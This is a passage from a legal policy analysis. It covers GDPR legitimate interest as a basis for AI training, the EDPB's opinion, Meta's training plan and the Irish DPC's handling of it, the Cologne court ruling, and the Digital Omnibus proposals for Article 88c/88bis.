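The chats are easier to justify as necessary than the forum posts. They show how this retailer's customers describe faults and which answers solved them, which would be hard to learn elsewhere. The retailer still has to remove names, addresses and payment details that the assistant doesn't need, and check whether synthetic conversations would work as well. If the manuals and chats already cover the same repairs as the forum posts, the retailer doesn't need the posts and can't rely on legitimate interest to use them. But if only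 the forum explains how to fix discontinued dishwashers, the retailer could collect those threads without the usernames and leave the rest of the forum alone.

In the balancing test, the chats raise the more obvious privacy concern. One customer, for instance, asks for a repair visit on a day when she isn't having dialysis. But the retailer can email its customers, wait two months before training and leave out anyone who opts out. These steps matter a lot because customers probably expect a shop to review their chats to improve its service, but are less likely to expect it to train a model on them.

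The forum's members have never dealt with the retailer, which can't email them because it has only their usernames. Their expectations about how their posts will be used depend mainly on the forum. The retailer has a reasonable case if the forum is open to everyone and warns members about scraping, but it should not scrape a forum that blocks scrapers. The private chats are therefore more likely to pass the test than the public posts.

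Even if the retailer passes the balancing test, it should remove sensitive details such as the dialysis appointment, which is health data, from the chats before training. The Board's leniency about sensitive data collected by accident applies only to scraping. Because the retailer collected the chats to solve customers' problems, it must also consider whether training a model on them is compatible with that purpose.

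When the retailer deploys the assistant, it has to repeat the test, this time for two groups. Forum members and past customers need protection from outputs that reveal their details. New customers may expect the assistant to use their messages to answer them, but they don't necessarily expect the retailer to use those messages to retrain it for everyone else.

The Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, that several companies had planned to train models on private messages between individuals, obtained through AI agents and similar tools, but had committed not to. It described such training as "not compliant with the GDPR", without the usual reference to the facts of each case. One reason for its concern was that people who write to an agent's user are unlikely to know that the agent exists. This differs from the retailer's case,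 where customers know that they are writing to the company.

### Certainty and practicability

Companies can't tell in advance whether they will pass the test, because its factors have no set weights. The law firm Freshfields, in *Navigating GDPR risks in AI*, read the opinion as support for legitimate interest but warned businesses not to treat it as definitive, partly because it leaves out special category data. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping resolve some of the uncertainty. Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements* quotes the lawyer Wouter Seinen, who said that the guidelines "do not answer every question" but offer greater certainty. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* advises that filtering, opt-out tools and measures against memorisation make a developer significantly more likely to pass.

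A fixed rule would be more predictable, but it would have to treat the retailer's assistant and a model trained on most of the web alike. The retailer can predict its result fairly well. Developers of general-purpose models face the most uncertainty because their data is the most varied and their uses are the least settled. They may learn their result only when a regulator checks. An Irish commissioner confirmed in April 2026 that the DPC can review how model providers apply the balancing test (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). In advice accompanying its *DPC AI Insights Report* in September 2026, the DPC recommends talking to the regulator early, which is easier for a large company with an office in Dublin than for a start-up.

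Other critics doubt that developers can carry out some of the measures. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praised the Board for admitting that a controller may not know what it has collected and that models can't easily unlearn, but complained that the requirements don't always reflect those admissions. The criticism is fair when applied to the duty to keep sensitive data out, which depends on software being able to recognise such data. It is weaker against the opinion's mitigating measures, because the Board offered them as examples and a controller can choose others.

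Zyte, which sells scraping services, objected in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* to turning robots.txt, a 30-year-old technical standard, into a legal barrier. It questioned how well a file written for robots can express a person's wishes and predicted that the rule would create accidental monopolies. Zyte has a point about wishes, since the site's owner writes the file and the people who post there usually have no say in it. But if those people know that the site blocks scrapers, the block still affects what they can expect, and the Board considers it for that reason in the balancing test.

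### Consent or opt-out

noyb argues that companies should ask for consent. When it complained about X in 2024, Max Schrems said that a company that deals directly with its users could simply show them a yes-or-no prompt, as companies already do for many other purposes. EPIC takes a harder line on scraping and wants the Board to declare that it is "nearly always" unlawful for AI training.

Consent is hardly workable for scraped data because a scraper has no relationship with the people concerned and usually can't identify them all. The EDPB draft also says that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent. Inside Privacy's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on Legitimate Interest as a Legal Basis* reports that the French regulator considers legitimate interest the most likely basis for AI developers because consent is hard to obtain. CIPL (2025), an industry-backed think tank, called legitimate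 interest "often the most appropriate ground" for AI training. But the difficulty of finding people doesn't answer noyb's argument about first-party data, because a social network can reach its users whenever they log in.

Opponents of consent also argue that people can withdraw it at any time, but a developer can't readily remove their data from a trained model. This is true, including for first-party data, but someone who objects under Article 21 after training faces the same obstacle. This difficulty is a reason to give people a choice before training, whichever legal basis the company uses.

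A company that needs consent leaves the data of people who never respond out of its training set, whereas one that offers an opt-out includes it. Including that data seems acceptable for a retailer's masked support chats. noyb has the stronger case when the data is years of personal posts and photographs, because many people won't have expected the training or noticed the email about it.

The GDPR doesn't go as far as noyb would like. It doesn't rank the legal bases, so a regulator can't insist on consent merely because a company could ask for it. The Board treated even an unconditional opt-out as an optional safeguard. In its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026), the technology industry group CCIA Europe opposed letting national laws require consent under a proposed GDPR article on AI. The Data Protection Commission's December statement reminded people of their right to opt out of AI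 training and encouraged them to learn how each company's opt-out works.

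## How regulators, courts and lawmakers have used the opinion since 2025

Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts is the main case in which a regulator has applied the opinion to a real company. According to the DPC (2025), Meta told it of the plan in March 2024. The plan covered public content from adult users across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The DPC found problems with the plan, Meta paused it in June, and the DPC put its four questions to the Board in September.

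After the Board answered, Meta revised its training plan and sent the DPC new documents. Training was due to start on 27 May 2025. The DPC took feedback from regulators in other countries and recommended further changes. On 21 May, it published a statement listing what Meta had done in response.

### Meta's safeguards compared with the opinion

Meta's objection form is the closest match to the Board's suggestions. Users don't have to give reasons, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) by Hamburg's regulator, HmbBfDI, so the form comes close to the unconditional opt-out the Board had proposed. Meta also notified users in 2024 and 2025 and kept the form open for over a year, which gave people time to object, as the Board wanted.

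Meta told the DPC that it had improved its de-identification, dataset filtering and output filters. The Board had mentioned all three, although the first two may do no more than meet the existing duty to minimise data. The updated risk assessments on the DPC's list were also already required. One of them, a "Compatibility Assessment", concerns the reuse of data for a new purpose, which the Board left out of the opinion. The DPC did not report what Meta had concluded or whether the regulator agreed.

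The list doesn't include publishing the balancing test or erasing data on request where the GDPR doesn't require it, both of which the Board also suggested. The DPC listed only some of Meta's measures, so Meta may have taken others.

HmbBfDI warned that the opt-out doesn't cover photos of someone, or posts about them, on other people's accounts. People without a Meta account have to use a separate form, which asks for more details and supporting documents. Meta also trains on what users type to its chatbot, and HmbBfDI reported that there was no way to object to that. If Meta relies on legitimate interest for this training too, Article 21 gives users a right to object whether or not Meta provides a form.

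The DPC called the improvements significant and let the start date pass without ordering Meta to stop, but it did not find that the training was lawful. Meta therefore had no official approval to cite against a later complaint, and its critics had no decision to challenge in court. The DPC also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards were working. It expected the report in October 2025 but did not commit in its statement to publishing it.

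### Objecting after training has started

On the day training began, HmbBfDI told users that a later objection would protect them only from future training. It said training data was "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that no current technique could remove its influence. This is hard to reconcile with the regulator's 2024 paper, in which it argued that language models store no personal data, although both positions could hold if a person's posts influence a model without being recoverable from it.

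noyb had made a related argument before the start date. On 14 May 2025 it sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, the formal step before seeking an injunction, and raised the possibility of a class action. It argued that Meta needed consent, and that people could not properly exercise their rights over models such as Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. Once others have copied the weights, Meta can't correct or recall every copy.

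That argument is stronger than noyb's general case for consent because it applies even if Meta's opt-out works perfectly. The Board's approach would be to test whether the published model is anonymous. The statement of 21 May does not mention such a test, so it is unclear whether the DPC examined the question.

### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's training plan. The court refused on 23 May 2025, two days after the DPC's statement and before training began.

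The judges accepted that training AI was a legitimate purpose. They found that no less intrusive means would work as well, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably and completely anonymise. When they weighed Meta's interest against users' rights, they drew on the Board's opinion and counted Meta's mitigating measures in its favour. Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could already find, and it had informed its users, who could object or make their posts private. It had also committed to leaving out direct identifiers such as users' names and email addresses.

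The court recognised that the posts would include some sensitive data. Drawing on the Court of Justice's search engine case, *GC and Others*, it held that the ban on processing sensitive data about people other than the user who posted it takes effect when the person concerned asks for removal. The EDPB proposed a similar approach to scraped data a year later, but added conditions on filtering and testing.

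The ruling shows that a court can use the opinion as a checklist, but it is weak authority for the view that such training is lawful. The judges made only the summary examination that urgent proceedings allow. They also noted that their view matched the DPC's, although the DPC had not found the training lawful. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected an application against Meta from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, for lack of urgency, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

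### How the DPC supervises AI now

The DPC handled Meta's plan much as it handles most AI products. According to its *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), the DPC dealt with companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. One of the DPC's main concerns was the use of legitimate interest for training.

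*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's full report, describes this work as a "voluntary, engagement-driven model" and distinguishes it from formal inquiries. A company shows the DPC a product before launch, and the DPC tries to influence the design before any processing begins.

Early advice suits AI training well because, if nobody can remove a person's data from a trained model, a change before training protects that person better than a fine afterwards. But the public sees little of the DPC's reasoning. When the DPC doesn't publish a recommendation, other developers can't learn how it weighed a particular safeguard, and the people whose data is involved can't check whether it did so correctly.

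The DPC took a firmer line in its statement of 4 December 2026, when it ruled out training on private messages and secured companies' commitments not to do it. It promised to monitor these commitments and take further action if necessary. It was less definite about special category data, such as health records that an AI agent might reach through a connected app. The DPC (2026) wrote that companies may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which restates the law without explaining what compliance requires. Several companies committed not to use such data, and the DPC was still in talks about this and other issues. The DPC did not name the companies, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they keep their commitments.

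In April 2025, the DPC opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train X's chatbot Grok. The inquiry includes the question of whether that use was lawful, which the 2024 court case had left undecided. A decision would test the opinion much more severely than the exchange with Meta did, because it would have to include a finding on legality, other regulators could object to the draft, and X could challenge the result in court.

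### A proposal to write the answer into the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, while regulators were working out how to apply the opinion, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, the law the opinion interprets. The proposal, called the Digital Omnibus, would add an Article 88c confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor thought the proposed article unnecessary. Their joint opinion of February 2026, which the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* summarises, said Opinion 28/2024 had already established that legitimate interest can serve as a legal basis "in some cases". They are right that the article would not create a new possibility. But developers complain about exactly the words "in some cases", so citing the opinion was unlikely to persuade them.

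National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position more than once. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft of 15 April explicitly opposed Article 88c. A draft of 21 May then contained new language suggesting that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest, according to *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026). By September the idea remained only in a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law but is not itself binding.

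Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July 2026 and with it the job of drafting compromises. Its September draft returned the clause to the main text as Article 88bis. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reported that more than 50 academics had already asked Ireland to step aside from digital files because so many technology companies have their European base there. Barry Colfer of the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin replied that Ireland takes the role of neutral broker seriously and that its position reflects a division found across the EU. Germany and other large countries informally supported the clause, so it is hard to attribute to Irish interests alone. The DPC is independent of the Irish government, so its request to the Board and the presidency's draft are not necessarily part of one policy.

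### The Council's text compared with the opinion

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text, explains that Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The table compares the two proposals with the existing law as the Board interpreted it.

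| Subject | Existing law and the opinion | Commission's Article 88c and related changes | Council's Article 88bis and related changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible, depending on the case | Expressly available, unless another law requires consent | Expressly available |
| Balancing test | Required | Required | Required, because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f) |
| Right to object | Article 21 applies; an unconditional opt-out is an optional safeguard | An unconditional right | Article 21 applies |
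| Special category data | Banned unless an exception applies; the Board did not analyse this | New exception for data that is incidental and residual | New exception for data that is incidental and residual; companies must delete what they find or, if they can't, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |

noyb reads the Council's text very differently. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group argued that processing in the context of AI would "automatically be lawful" and that companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over people's rights. Its chair, Max Schrems, called this "digital expropriation". noyb pointed out that the clause would reach posts people wrote decades ago, as well as data about people who have never been customers of an AI company.

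The word "automatically" overstates the article's effect if the balancing test survives. KIberblick reports that it does, because the test is part of the legal basis that the article invokes. But the article could still influence the result. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European federation of education unions, warned of a presumption that AI development has significant value for society, which would tilt the balance against students and teachers. That danger is more plausible than automatic legality. A company could tell a judge that lawmakers had singled out AI as deserving support, and the judge might give the company's interest more weight than the Board's opinion would.

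noyb is on firmer ground about safeguards. The Council added references to the right to object in Article 21 and to companies' general duty under Article 24 to put measures in place, and noyb observed that both would apply anyway. For processing based on legitimate interest, this is correct. The Commission's version would have given people more, since it turned the unconditional opt-out, which the Board had treated as voluntary, into a right. Under the Council's version, a company could again ask people for reasons. Meta's form would then exceed the legal minimum, and a competitor could offer less.

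ETUCE also complained that Ireland's September draft had dropped the Commission's wording on data minimisation, transparency and children. The change removes less protection than it appears to, because the GDPR's general rules on minimisation and transparency would still apply to AI, and controllers must already take particular account of children under Article 6(1)(f). ETUCE considers that provision too weak to protect pupils.

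### Would the change give companies certainty?

Supporters of the clause want companies to get the same answer in every country. In the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), sent while the clause was not in the main text, industry groups argued that a recital would not give businesses enough certainty and might lead countries to interpret the law differently. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said the whole package would cut compliance costs and help innovation.

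Some supporters of Article 88c distrust the regulators. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) backed the provision but regretted that governments had dropped Article 41a, which would have given a body other than the EDPB authority to interpret what counts as personal data. It argues that the EDPB belongs to an enforcement culture that resists meaningful limits on that concept. On this view, another opinion from the Board can't solve the problem, however clear.

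Article 88bis would settle less than the industry hopes. It would make it very difficult to argue that AI training can never rest on legitimate interest, or that it always needs consent, but few regulators held those positions after the opinion. A developer would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest, and the results of those two steps are hard to predict. The Cologne judges applied both steps to Meta without a special article.

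The exception for sensitive data would probably change more in practice. At present, a single sensitive item can bring a whole scraped dataset under the ban. The Council's exception would protect developers who did not set out to collect such data. The EDPB reported that the two data protection bodies welcomed the aim but wanted a clearer scope and safeguards at every stage of the system's life. Given their reaction, this part seems more likely to survive the negotiations.

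A third change concerns pseudonymised data. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which the EDPB and the Supervisor strongly opposed. The Council kept the definition and proposed a new Article 25a. According to KIberblick, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it, but it would become personal again if that recipient passed it to someone who can. This resembles the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. A developer that buys pseudonymised training data might therefore fall outside the GDPR, but a contractor working for someone else would still be covered.

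### Votes so far and the next steps

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany objected to weak protection for trade secrets, among other things, rather than to AI training itself. It had also wanted the Commission to study the effects of the changes first.

*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Spain opposed the AI clause because it wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should stay neutral between technologies. They have a point, because a company that analyses the same posts without AI would have no equivalent clause to rely on, even if its processing were less intrusive.

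The European Parliament has yet to take a position, and its two lead negotiators disagree about the purpose of the proposal. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said she would not compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments, according to Ströbele Romero.

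Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that, and any part of Article 88bis may change or disappear before they agree. The article is not yet law, so a company that trains a model now must still meet the GDPR's existing test, which regulators apply with the help of the Board's opinion.
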